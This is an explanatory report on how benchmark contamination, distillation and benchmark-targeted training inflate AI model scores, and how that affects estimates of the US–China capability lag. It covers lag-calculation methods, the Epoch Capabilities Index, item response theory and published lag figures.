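# Benchmark inflation in distilled models and its effect on estimates of the US–China capability lag

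## What benchmark inflation and capability lag are

In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro, a large language model that anyone can download. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model and published estimates that it trailed the best American models by about two months based on the scores DeepSeek had reported, and by about eight months based on CAISI's own tests. Why do the estimates differ, and which should someone use if they need a single figure?

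Analysts usually measure the capability lag between Chinese and American AI in months. They find the earliest American model that scored as well as a new Chinese model on a set of test tasks, and count the time between the two releases. But a developer can prepare a model for well-known tests, so that it does better on them than on new tasks of the same kind. This difference is called benchmark inflation. If Chinese models' scores are more inflated than American models' scores, this method underestimates the lag.

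### The terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a set of graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly.

The frontier is the best publicly released performance at a given date. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, raised the frontier on several benchmarks that day. This definition excludes models used only internally, and American companies often use their strongest models internally for months before selling them. For this reason, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an essay in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, adds two months to the US lead, though the figure is its writer's personal estimate.

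An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. DeepSeek V4 is open-weight, while GPT-5.4 is closed and customers reach it through OpenAI's servers. Many published lag figures compare open models with closed ones, and readers take them as figures for China, although some open models, such as Meta's Llama, are American. For recent years this makes little difference. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis by the team that runs the WeirdML coding benchmark, repeated its open-versus-closed comparison with Chinese open models alone. The results were basically the same back to July 2024, when Llama 3.1 came out, but before then the Chinese-only gap was notably larger.

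Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. For example, a lab might collect a million answers from Anthropic's Claude and train its own model to give similar ones. The teacher model can also be the lab's own. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then a single model that learned from all of them. So the word "distilled" in a technical report does not by itself mean that a lab copied an American product.

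Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions, answers or hidden tests in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, such as when a web crawler collects competition problems with their solutions and nobody filters them out. In benchmark-targeted training, a lab deliberately trains on tasks that resemble the benchmark, but not on the benchmark's own items, to raise its score. For example, a company can commission ten thousand new olympiad-style problems because an olympiad benchmark will appear first in its launch chart, without breaking the benchmark's rules.

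Benchmark inflation is the part of a model's score that does not carry over to comparable tasks it has not been prepared for. If a model solves 80% of a published mathematics test and 65% of a newly written, equally hard one, 15 percentage points of the first score are inflation. In practice, the main difficulty is establishing that the two tests are equally hard.

A private benchmark is one whose makers do not publish its tasks, such as CAISI's PortBench, in which models rewrite command-line tools in a different programming language. A semi-private benchmark is one whose tasks some outside parties may have seen, such as the set of abstract puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps back for ARC-AGI-2. A held-out test is any test the model cannot have trained on, because its tasks are private or were written after training ended. An olympiad in May is held out for a model whose training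 stopped in March. Held-out tests rule out contamination but not benchmark-targeted training, because a lab can train on the same type of task without seeing the items. The WeirdML team suspects that this happens with private benchmarks too, though less than with public ones.

Capability lag is the number of months between a US model reaching a level of capability and a Chinese model reaching it. DeepSeek's R1 appeared on 20 January 2025 and matched o1-preview on several benchmarks, which gives a lag of about 4.3 months. This is a backward-looking lag, the age of the US model that the best Chinese model of January 2025 matched. The forward-looking lag is the time Chinese models will take to match today's best US model, which nobody can know until they have matched it. Policy debates are mostly about the forward-looking lag, but nearly all measurements are of the backward-looking one.

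### Real gains, inflated scores and uneven skill

Suppose a lab trains its model on half a million solutions written by a stronger American model, and its model can then solve new problems, written later by people unconnected to the lab, that it couldn't solve before. The lab's model has gained capability. The lab may have broken the American company's terms of use, but the score is genuine, and an analyst estimating how far behind the model is today has no reason to discount it.

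Subtracting the capability that Chinese labs gained through distillation would measure how far behind China would be if its labs had no American models to learn from. ChinaTalk's essay puts that lag at 13 to 14 months and the actual lag at six to seven. Much of the first figure comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which based its estimate on computing power. The top US labs have roughly 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead, given the historical relation between computing power and capability. The institute estimated that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. This number is rough because the institute had little evidence to calibrate it, chiefly DeepSeek's own distillation experiments with R1. But it is an estimate of capability that Chinese labs really acquired, so subtracting it from their scores as though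 it were inflation would wrongly double the measured lag.

Inflation is the part of a benchmark score that does not carry over to new tasks, and distillation can produce it alongside a real gain. If training on a stronger model's outputs lifts a student's score by 20 points on a famous benchmark but by 12 on a fresh test of the same skill, then 12 points are capability and eight are inflation. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, takes roughly this view of the leading Chinese open models. He presumes that their makers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the closed American labs do, since they want to look as if they are always close behind, but he calls it "incredibly naive and incorrect" to explain their standing by overfitting alone. Lambert is an informed observer, but he offers this view as a prior.

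Uneven skill is easy to mistake for inflation because both produce high scores on some tests and low scores on others. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro solved 97% of a set of competition mathematics problems and 46% of the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 100% and 79%. This contrast alone is not evidence of inflation, because competition mathematics and abstract puzzles require different skills, and a lab can be better at teaching one of them. To find inflation, an analyst has to compare a familiar test with a fresh test of the same skill.

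That comparison is hard to make because the existing private benchmarks cover different subjects from the public ones. When the WeirdML team sorted its 17 benchmarks by subject, the gap between open and closed models was clearly larger in the "reasoning" group, where all three benchmarks were private, than in the others. The team thought privacy was probably more important than subject, but said it had too little data to conclude much about subjects.

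Uneven skill does affect a lag estimate, through the weight given to each field. A model that is strong in mathematics and weak in abstract reasoning has a short lag in the first and a long lag in the second, so its overall lag depends on how the analyst weights them. CAISI weighted five fields equally. Doubling the weight of mathematics would have brought V4 Pro closer to the frontier without changing any score. In another Interconnects post, Lambert complains that composite indexes compress "far too many error bars, stories, and weaknesses into one metric", though he expects people to keep using them to inform policy. One remedy is to report a lag for a single field. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, did this in October 2026 on its *Open-weight models* page, which puts open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities.

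### Why only the difference in inflation changes the lag

An invented example shows how inflation affects the measured lag. Four American models come out four months apart, and a Chinese model, X, comes out on the same day as the last one. The third column gives the score each model would get on fresh tasks. The other columns give scores on a public benchmark under three assumptions about which models' scores are inflated and by how much.

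| Model | Release | Fresh tasks | All inflated by 10 | Only X inflated by 10 | Only US inflated by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US model A | January 2025 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| US model B | May 2025 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| US model C | September 2025 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| US model D | January 2026 | 70 | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| Chinese model X | January 2026 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| **Lag of X** | | **8 months** | **8 months** | **4 months** | **12 months** |

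On fresh tasks, X matches model B, which is eight months old. If every score rises by ten points, X still matches B and the lag is still eight months. If only X gains ten points, it matches model C and the lag falls to four months. If only the American models gain ten points, X matches model A and the lag grows to a year.

Inflation therefore affects the lag only through differential inflation, the inflation of X minus that of the model it is compared with. If X had carried 15 points of inflation and the American models five, the lag would again have been four months, as with ten and zero. The frontier in this example rises ten points every four months, so ten points of differential inflation change the lag by four months. They would change it by less if the frontier moved faster.

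Finding that a Chinese model's score is inflated therefore proves nothing about the lag until someone runs the same check on comparable American models, whose scores may also be inflated. An appendix to *How far behind are open models* describes known leaks from two private benchmarks that favour closed models: OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and some ARC-AGI tasks have been exposed through companies' APIs. If either leak raised closed models' scores, those models crossed each threshold too early and the measured gap is too long. The appendix, which Claude Opus 4.7 wrote and the human team lightly edited, gives the direction of the error but doesn't estimate its size.

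Even if the two countries' newest models are equally inflated, the lag estimate can be wrong, because the calculation compares a new Chinese model with an *older* American one. Suppose a benchmark came out in June 2025. Model B, released in May, could not have trained on it, but models X and D could. If X and D each gained ten points from doing so, X would score 60 against B's uninflated 50 and appear to match model C, making the estimated lag four months instead of eight. This error is most likely when a benchmark came out after the older American model and before the new Chinese one, and comparing the two countries' newest models would not detect it.

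The example also keeps every score well away from 0 and 100%. Near either end, a point of score no longer represents a constant amount of capability, so inflating scores by the same number of points can shift the match slightly.

### Who uses lag estimates

One use of lag estimates is to judge export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China to keep a lead, and the lag is the most quoted evidence of whether that lead exists and whether the restrictions are working. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, a policy paper from the company that makes Claude, argues that democracies must stay ahead and credits export controls with protecting their advantage in computing power. The controls themselves rest on other grounds. For instance, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule in November on remote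 access to advanced chips, it said the rule would close a way around existing restrictions and gave no lag figure. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November and requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China.

People use estimates of the lag to judge what chip controls will do. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* puts Chinese labs "only around six months behind" and suggests that this may soon change. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap at up to nine months. If differential inflation has made the baseline lag look shorter than it was, the controls have been working better than they appear to, and a later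 widening could partly reflect better measurement.

A single model release can change perceptions of the lag. In July 2026, after new models from Moonshot AI and Alibaba, Chow (2026) reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the US lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Chow listed decisions then open in Washington, including how tightly to control access to the best American models and whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the US. The earlier release of DeepSeek's V4 had instead eased concern about the US lead. DeepSeek's engineers estimated that V4 was about three to six months behind the frontier, a wider gap than CAISI inferred from DeepSeek's own scores. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations,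 found the engineers' estimate broadly consistent with a US lead of roughly seven months.

The lag is also used in the debate about slowing AI development, to judge how much American companies can slow down. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for American companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In a passage quoted in ChinaTalk by Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, he argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because beyond that point Chinese projects that have not slowed would pull ahead. By this reasoning, a two-month lead leaves almost no room to slow down and an eight-month lead leaves some. Amodei's follow-up in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation with speed limits on AI development and still calls for export controls.

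The same lag estimate is also used to support the opposite argument. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, said that the US was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and concluded that every month counts. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him while arguing that China could not keep up without American help. ChinaTalk's essay reaches a similar view from its own figures. If Chinese labs depend on following American ones, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the US lead would survive a longer slowdown than the raw number of months implies.

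Qian doubts that the size of the lead matters much. On a trip to Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a larger lead how large would be enough, and none seemed to have a clear answer.

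## Calculating a lag from benchmark scores and release dates

Calculating a lag requires benchmark scores and release dates for both countries' models. Analysts differ in how they combine benchmarks into one score and in what they count as a match, and these choices can change the estimated lag by several months.

### Threshold crossing

The simplest procedure is to list each US model that set a new best score, find the first Chinese model that scored at least as high, and count the months between the two releases. This gives a lag of 4.3 months for o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1.

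A single pair of models can be unrepresentative, so the table below repeats the count for later US models. The scores are those Epoch AI published in September 2026 for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. The table leaves out two US releases that raised the frontier by less than half a point.

| US model | Score | Release | First Chinese model to reach it | Release | Lag in months |
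|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 135.8 | 12 Sep 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 (139.7) | 20 Jan 2025 | 4.3 |
| o1 | 142.7 | 17 Dec 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking (144.8) | 25 Jul 2025 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 31 Mar 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking (144.8) | 25 Jul 2025 | 3.8 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 16 Apr 2025 | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 27 Jan 2026 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 7 Aug 2025 | GLM-5.1 (150.9) | 7 Apr 2026 | 8.0 |
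| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 18 Nov 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max (153.6) | 19 May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 11 Dec 2025 | Kimi K3 (157.3) | 16 Jul 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 5 Feb 2026 | Kimi K3 (157.3) | 16 Jul 2026 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 5 Mar 2026 | none by the end of August 2026 | | more than 5.9 |

The eight completed lags average 6.4 months. That average excludes GPT-5.4 Pro and the stronger US models that followed it because no Chinese model had reached their level. Short lags finish before long ones, so an average of completed lags tends to be too short for recent models.

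Some analysts start from the Chinese model and look for the earliest US model that scored at least as high. This can give a different lag than starting from the US model, because the frontier rises in steps and a new model usually scores between two of them. R1's 139.7 lies between o1-preview's 135.8 and o1's 142.7. Starting from o1-preview's score gives a lag of 4.3 months. Starting from R1's score gives a lag of 1.1 months, because the earliest US model to match it was o1, released only 34 days before R1. A reader who sees only the final figure can't tell which method was used.

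### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

Threshold crossing on a single benchmark stops working once the best models approach full marks, and many pairs of models never took the same test. Epoch built its index to get round both problems. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They started with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, having dropped any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They then assumed that one formula produces every score:

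score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that together best reproduce all the scores. This is possible because some models have taken the same tests. Suppose model A took an easy test and a medium one, and model B took the medium test and a hard one. Their scores on the medium test show how the two models compare, and that comparison shows how much harder the hard test is than the easy one, although neither model took both.

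Adding the same amount to every C and D would not change any predicted score, so the scale needs a fixed point. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, to zero and its slope to one. Epoch rescales the result for its public index, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The method treats capability as a single number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is not true. For example, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images. Few models do well on the newest and hardest benchmarks, so the fit has little information about them and probably overestimates their difficulty. An inflated score also raises C. The model's other results dilute this effect if the lab has prepared for only one benchmark, but not if it has prepared for most of them.

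Each new batch of results also changes the earlier scores. In the data for its study of open models through May 2026, Epoch AI scored GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4, but by September the score had risen to 161.7. At the recent pace of progress, that difference equals about two months of lag, so an analyst should take all scores from the same edition of the data.

Epoch AI uses benchmark scores to calculate a US–China lag for each day. It takes the best Chinese model released by that day, finds the latest US frontier model that scored no higher, allowing a difference of one point, and counts the time since that model's release. In May 2024, for example, a Chinese model matched GPT-4, which had been released 14 months earlier.

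Averaging over days matters because the lag grows between Chinese releases. On the day R1 came out, o1-preview was 4.3 months old. On 27 May 2025, the day before DeepSeek updated R1, the best Chinese model still matched only o1-preview, which by then was 8.4 months old. An analyst who measures the lag only on the days when Chinese models come out records its low points and so underestimates the average.

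### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. It works with single tasks rather than whole benchmarks. In its one-parameter form, the chance p that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the model has a 50% chance. If θ is one unit higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is two units higher, 88%.

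Rearranging the formula gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = θ − δ. The left side is the log-odds of success, so a model that is one unit better than another has log-odds one unit higher on every task. The analyst records which models solved which tasks, fits all the θ and δ values together, and fixes one value to anchor the scale, as with the index. Because the formula accounts for difficulty, it doesn't penalise a model for taking harder tasks. Epoch's index uses much the same mathematics, but with a benchmark's average score in place of the result on a single task and an extra slope for each benchmark.

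To convert a fitted ability θ into a date, analysts usually take the US models that set a new best θ, plot their abilities against their release dates and fit a straight line, θ = a + bt, where t is the date, b is the pace of progress and a is a constant. A Chinese model with ability θ_C matches the US trend at the date (θ_C − a)/b, and its lag is the time from that date to its release.

The same step works on any scale that puts ability in one number, including the ECI. Epoch AI fitted a line to the frontier since September 2024, which rises by 14 points a year. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 157.3 on 16 July 2026. The line reaches that score around 10 February 2026, which gives a lag of 5.1 months. Threshold crossing gives 5.3 months counting from GPT-5.3 Codex, the last US frontier model that K3 beat, or 4.4 months counting from GPT-5.4 Pro, the next one up. Fitting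 a line avoids the choice between these two models but assumes that progress was steady.

### Why points are not months

A difference in percentage points is a poor measure of a lag in time. On a benchmark with a difficulty of zero and a slope of one, a model with a capability of 0 scores 50% and a model with a capability of 1 scores 73%, so one unit of capability adds 23 points. Models with capabilities of 3 and 4 score 95% and 98%, so the same unit adds only about three. Two models with nearly equal scores near the top of a benchmark may therefore differ in capability as much as two models with very different scores near the middle.

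Index points don't have this problem, but the number of months they represent depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the ECI frontier rose by six points a year, so a two-point gap equaled four months. At 14 points a year, the same gap equals less than two months. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, longer than any model since. When DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 in May 2024, it was three points behind the best US model and had a lag of 14 months. Kimi K3 was five points behind the best US model in July 2026, but its lag was about five months.

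### Looking backward and forward

The 4.3 months between the releases of o1-preview and R1 were both the backward-looking lag in January 2025 and the forward-looking lag in September 2024.

If both countries improve at the same steady pace, the forward-looking and backward-looking lags are equal. Otherwise, the backward-looking lag is the gap in points divided by the US pace, and the forward-looking lag is the same gap divided by the Chinese pace. Between R1 and Kimi K3, the Chinese frontier on the ECI rose by about 12 points a year. At that pace, Chinese models would need about 5.2 months to make up K3's five-point deficit, compared with a backward-looking lag of 4.4 months at the US pace of 14 points a year. The forward-looking lag is a forecast, because the benchmark data measure the current gap but not the future Chinese pace. The estimate of 12 points a year comes from only two models,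 both of them big jumps when they appeared, and new export controls or better defences against distillation could slow progress.

### The published figures

Most published estimates rest on public benchmarks or on a mixture of public and private ones.

| Source | Date or period | Comparison | Lag in months | Data and method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to December 2025 | China and US | average 7, range 4 to 14 | ECI, day by day, match within one point |
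| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | open and closed | 3.5, rounded to 3 | ECI, match unless the difference is statistically significant |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | open and closed | 4 | ECI, day by day, loose statistical match |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | open and closed | about 2 to 3.5 | Artificial Analysis index, on release days |
| thezvi | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | one Chinese model and the frontier | 4 to 7 | personal judgement, public release dates |
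| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | open and closed | 4.8 and 6 | average of four benchmarks for AI agents |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | open and closed | 3 to 6 | reported in the press without a method |
| Barry | October 2026 | open and closed | 6 to 7 | cyber benchmarks only |

The lowest figures come from *How far behind is open-source AI?* by yaroslavvb (2026), a developer who used the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. For each record-setting open model, the developer found the earliest closed model with at least the same score and measured the time between their releases. Starting from open models and measuring only on release days both shorten the estimated lag.

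The choice of benchmarks matters even more. On the Artificial Analysis index, DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was 2.2 months old. On Epoch's September scores, the same rule pairs V4 Pro with GPT-5, which was 8.5 months old. For GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, the two indexes give lags of 3.4 and 6.9 months, respectively. The version of the Artificial Analysis index described on its *GLM-5.3 (max)* page combines nine evaluations, while Epoch's ECI draws on dozens.

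The Artificial Analysis index also changes its tests from time to time, so scores from different months may not be comparable. GLM-5.3 scored 60 on an earlier version. In November 2026, after what he described as a change in methodology, Ahmed gave scores of 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, then the leading Chinese model, and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. The drop from 60 to 47 does not mean that Chinese models had become worse. yaroslavvb avoided this problem by using one version for all models back to 2023, but its tests are so hard that the oldest models score near zero and their order is unreliable.

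Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, divided the history of language models into three eras and chose separate benchmarks for each. They found that in the reasoning era, which began with o1-preview, an open model took 8.5 months to close the gap. That is about twice the 4.3 months above, because on their benchmarks R1 fell 12 points short and only R1's May 2025 update caught up. In the current era of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, but three eras are little evidence for a trend, and six months is about 70% of 8.5.

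The blogger thezvi, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, estimated that the model was four to seven months behind, not counting its weaker generalisation and missing features. The estimate from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, appears in Ahmed's article.

Ahmed also describes an Epoch report as finding a six-to-seven-month "gap in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the source of the figure, estimates the lag in cyber capabilities using a version of the ECI built for cybersecurity. The figure is therefore the age of the level GLM-5.3 had reached in that field, not the model's distance from Opus 5.5. Barry did not present it as China's general lag.

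Epoch AI's seven-month figure is the lag between Chinese and US models, while its three-month figure is the lag between open and closed models over almost the same period. In the summer of 2024, the best open model was Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which Epoch rated on par with the best closed model until o1-mini appeared that September. The open-closed gap was zero for those weeks, while Chinese models were still behind. Epoch also defined a match more loosely for the open-closed figure.

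### Why an eight-point gap became four months

Epoch AI reports that between January and May 2026 the best open models were on average eight points behind the best closed ones, and that the lag was four months. But at a rate of 14 points a year, a gap of eight points is equivalent to a lag of 6.9 months.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch defines a match. It resamples its benchmark scores many times with replacement, refits the index each time, and counts an open model as matching an older closed model if it beats that model in at least 5% of the resamples, even if it does worse in all the others. When Epoch required the open model's main score to be higher, the estimated lag rose to six months.

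Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in that edition, against 150.0 for GPT-5 and 153.5 for Gemini 3 Pro. A strict comparison matches it to GPT-5, released in August 2025. If it beat Gemini 3 Pro in at least one resample in 20, the looser rule would match it to that model instead, released in November 2025, and shorten the lag by more than three months.

About one month of the difference remains. This could be because Epoch counts from the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better, which is later than the date a line through the frontier would give. Uncertainty about the gap could also account for it, since Epoch's 90% interval runs from 7 to 11 points, or 6 to 9.4 months at 14 points a year.

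Under the looser rule, the less certain a model's score is, the more easily it counts as level with a stronger model, so limited testing shortens the estimated lag. The strict rule is better for a headline figure because it counts the open model as having caught up only when that is more likely than not, rather than whenever it can't be ruled out.

### What release dates leave out

All these procedures treat a model's release date as the date its developer reached that level, but developers finish training earlier. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate a delay of 114 days for Claude Fable 5, assuming Anthropic finished Mythos, the model behind it, in mid-February 2026. Comparing when the two sides finished training means adding the US delay to the lag and subtracting the Chinese delay. If a Chinese lab released its model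 immediately after training, a 114-day US delay would turn a five-month lag into almost nine months. Cloutier and colleagues note that long delays are not new, so they don't explain why catch-up times have shortened. However, they do make the lag in any one year look shorter than the gap between the laboratories.

Epoch AI says its estimate of the gap between open and closed models may be too low, partly because leading closed labs hold back some of their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. It also notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. Unreleased models matter when judging national capability, but can be ignored when measuring the lag between products that customers can buy.

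A model's release date can be ambiguous. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. The lag to Kimi K2.5, the first Chinese model to reach o3's level, is 13.2 months from the announcement or 9.4 months from the release. Z.ai published benchmark scores for GLM-5.3 and promised the model's weights within two weeks, according to Business Standard's *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model*, and a two-week delay would be more than a tenth of a four-month lag.

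Threshold crossing is also sensitive to luck, because the first model to cross a level may have done so through a chance high score. Qwen3-235B-Thinking beat Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 0.14 points, and its own score was uncertain by about two points either way. If it had scored 0.2 points lower, the first Chinese model to cross would have been DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released two months later, and the estimated lag would have been 6.0 months instead of 3.8.

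The more models a country enters, the more random error in the scores helps it. Suppose five Chinese models are each truly one point short of a US model's level, and each score has a standard error of about one point, roughly what Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 implies. Each model then has a 16% chance of appearing to cross that level, and the chance that at least one does is 58%. Random error also helps American models, because the highest of several noisy US scores tends to overstate the level Chinese models must reach, which delays the apparent crossing. The two effects cancel only if both countries enter similar numbers of models with similar errors. An analyst can reduce the problem by fitting a line through many models on each side, or by waiting for a second Chinese model to cross the same level.

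## How distillation and benchmark training raise scores

Lag estimates use benchmark scores to measure capability, but a score can overstate a model's capability for four reasons. Benchmark questions can enter the model's training data directly or through the outputs of a teacher model. A lab can also run reinforcement learning on tasks that resemble a benchmark, or test many versions of a model and publish the best result. All four can happen at both American and Chinese labs.

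### Benchmark questions in the training data

A language model first learns by predicting the next word across a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. If a forum thread in that collection gives a competition problem and then its solution, training makes the model a little more likely to write that solution after that problem. Well-known problems appear on many pages, so the effect builds up, and an evaluator who later gives the model the same problem may get back a remembered answer. The model may also have learned some mathematics from the thread, but remembering the answer does not help it solve new problems.

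Robert and Qader's 2026 review of research on training models for mathematical reasoning, *One Symptom, Three Levers*, describes models that could complete from memory half of the 2024 problems from AIME, an American math competition, but failed on benchmarks released after their training ended.

How much a leak adds to a score depends on how good the model already is. Suppose a share f of a benchmark's questions leaked, a model recalls a leaked answer with probability r, and it would solve any question unaided with probability p. Its expected score is

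p + f·r·(1 − p)

because recall helps only on questions the model would have missed. If a fifth of the questions leaked and a model recalls all of them, a model that could solve 50% unaided scores 60%, while one that could solve 80% scores 84%. Equal contamination has shrunk the gap between them from 30 points to 24. That doesn't change the lag, however, unless the older American models had finished training before the questions leaked.

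Labs try to remove benchmark questions from their training data, usually by deleting text that shares long runs of words with a known test. These filters miss translations and reworded copies.

### Benchmark material from a teacher model

A teacher model can supply many reworded copies of benchmark answers. If an American model has memorised part of a benchmark and another lab collects a million of its mathematics solutions, some will be answers to benchmark questions in the American model's own words. These will pass the lab's filter for benchmark text, and the new model will learn them without its makers knowing. The student's scores on those questions will then be inflated about as much as its teacher's, but an older American model's may not be inflated at all.

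The prompts can also inflate scores, even if the teacher has memorised nothing. An easy way for a lab to get thousands of prompts for the teacher is to write variations on existing test questions. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They gave ChatGPT ten question-and-answer pairs from Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions about subjects on Wikipedia, and had it write 6,000 similar but distinct pairs. They then trained Meta's LLaMA models on these pairs. For comparison, they trained the same models on a broad mixture of ChatGPT conversations instead.

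| Model | Natural Questions score, no extra training | After broad ChatGPT data | After benchmark-like ChatGPT data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | | |

Training on only 6,000 short examples closed seven points of the 11-point gap between the larger model and ChatGPT. The model learned what this benchmark's questions look like and to answer them in a few words. Only some of that would help on other factual tests. The experiment shows that a lab can raise a targeted score with little training data, but the team did not run a second factual test that would show how much of the gain was inflation.

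### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

At the time of the study, developers were training small open models on ChatGPT's answers and announcing that the models had nearly caught up with it. Vicuna's developers claimed that their model had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In the main part of the study, Gudibande and colleagues tested this idea by training three base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on a broad set of ChatGPT output. They used up to 150 million tokens (word fragments), mostly from conversations that users had posted online.

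About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on standard benchmarks of knowledge, factual recall and coding, these models did no better than before imitation training, and sometimes did worse. Starting from a larger base model raised the benchmark scores, but adding more ChatGPT output to the training data did not.

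The team concluded that the models had learned ChatGPT's style but little of its knowledge. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did the same 13% of the time before fine-tuning and 81% of the time after fine-tuning on 150 million tokens. Crowd workers without expert knowledge gave credit for confident, well-organised answers that were wrong.

Gudibande and colleagues noted that ChatGPT's training data might have included the benchmarks, which would have exaggerated its lead. They also noted that they had only trained models to copy ChatGPT's answers, and that using ChatGPT to guide reinforcement learning might have worked better. In their 2023 study, human raters overestimated the imitation models and benchmarks showed their weaknesses, whereas critics now suspect that benchmarks overstate the abilities of Chinese models.

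### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several attempts at each problem, a program checks the final answers, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that passed. Robert and Qader describe a common version in which the model writes eight attempts at each problem, each up to 16,000 tokens long, and gets a single mark for each attempt.

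Training on practice problems works best for tasks that a program can mark, such as mathematics problems with one numerical answer or code that must pass a set of tests. Benchmark makers also prefer these tasks because a program can mark them. A lab that wants more practice problems can therefore copy the format of a public benchmark, and the model will learn whatever helps it pass. Much of what it learns is general skill, such as checking its own algebra, but some is specific to the format. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that has practised on thousands of imitation AIME problems may learn to reject any result outside that range. This habit also helps on next year's AIME, so detecting it would take a test of the same mathematics in a different format.

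Reinforcement learning can also raise a score without teaching the model much. Robert and Qader report that even random rewards can improve the benchmark results of Alibaba's Qwen models. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the improvement has to come from something already in the models, and they trace it to earlier training on text. Meta's Llama and the American open model OLMo don't show the effect. The models tested were mostly small, so the finding is weak evidence about China's most advanced models. Still, it means that a jump in a model's score after reinforcement learning doesn't prove the model has gained new ability.

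### Publishing the best of many versions

Suppose a lab tests 20 versions of a model on the same benchmark and publishes only the highest score. Luck then helps the lab just as it helps a country that enters many models. If β̂ₖ is the measured score of version k, then

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂ₖ]

so the expected best score is higher than the expected score of any one version, even if the versions are equally good. The luck disappears when someone tests the model again. Nothing has changed inside the model, only the number that people see.

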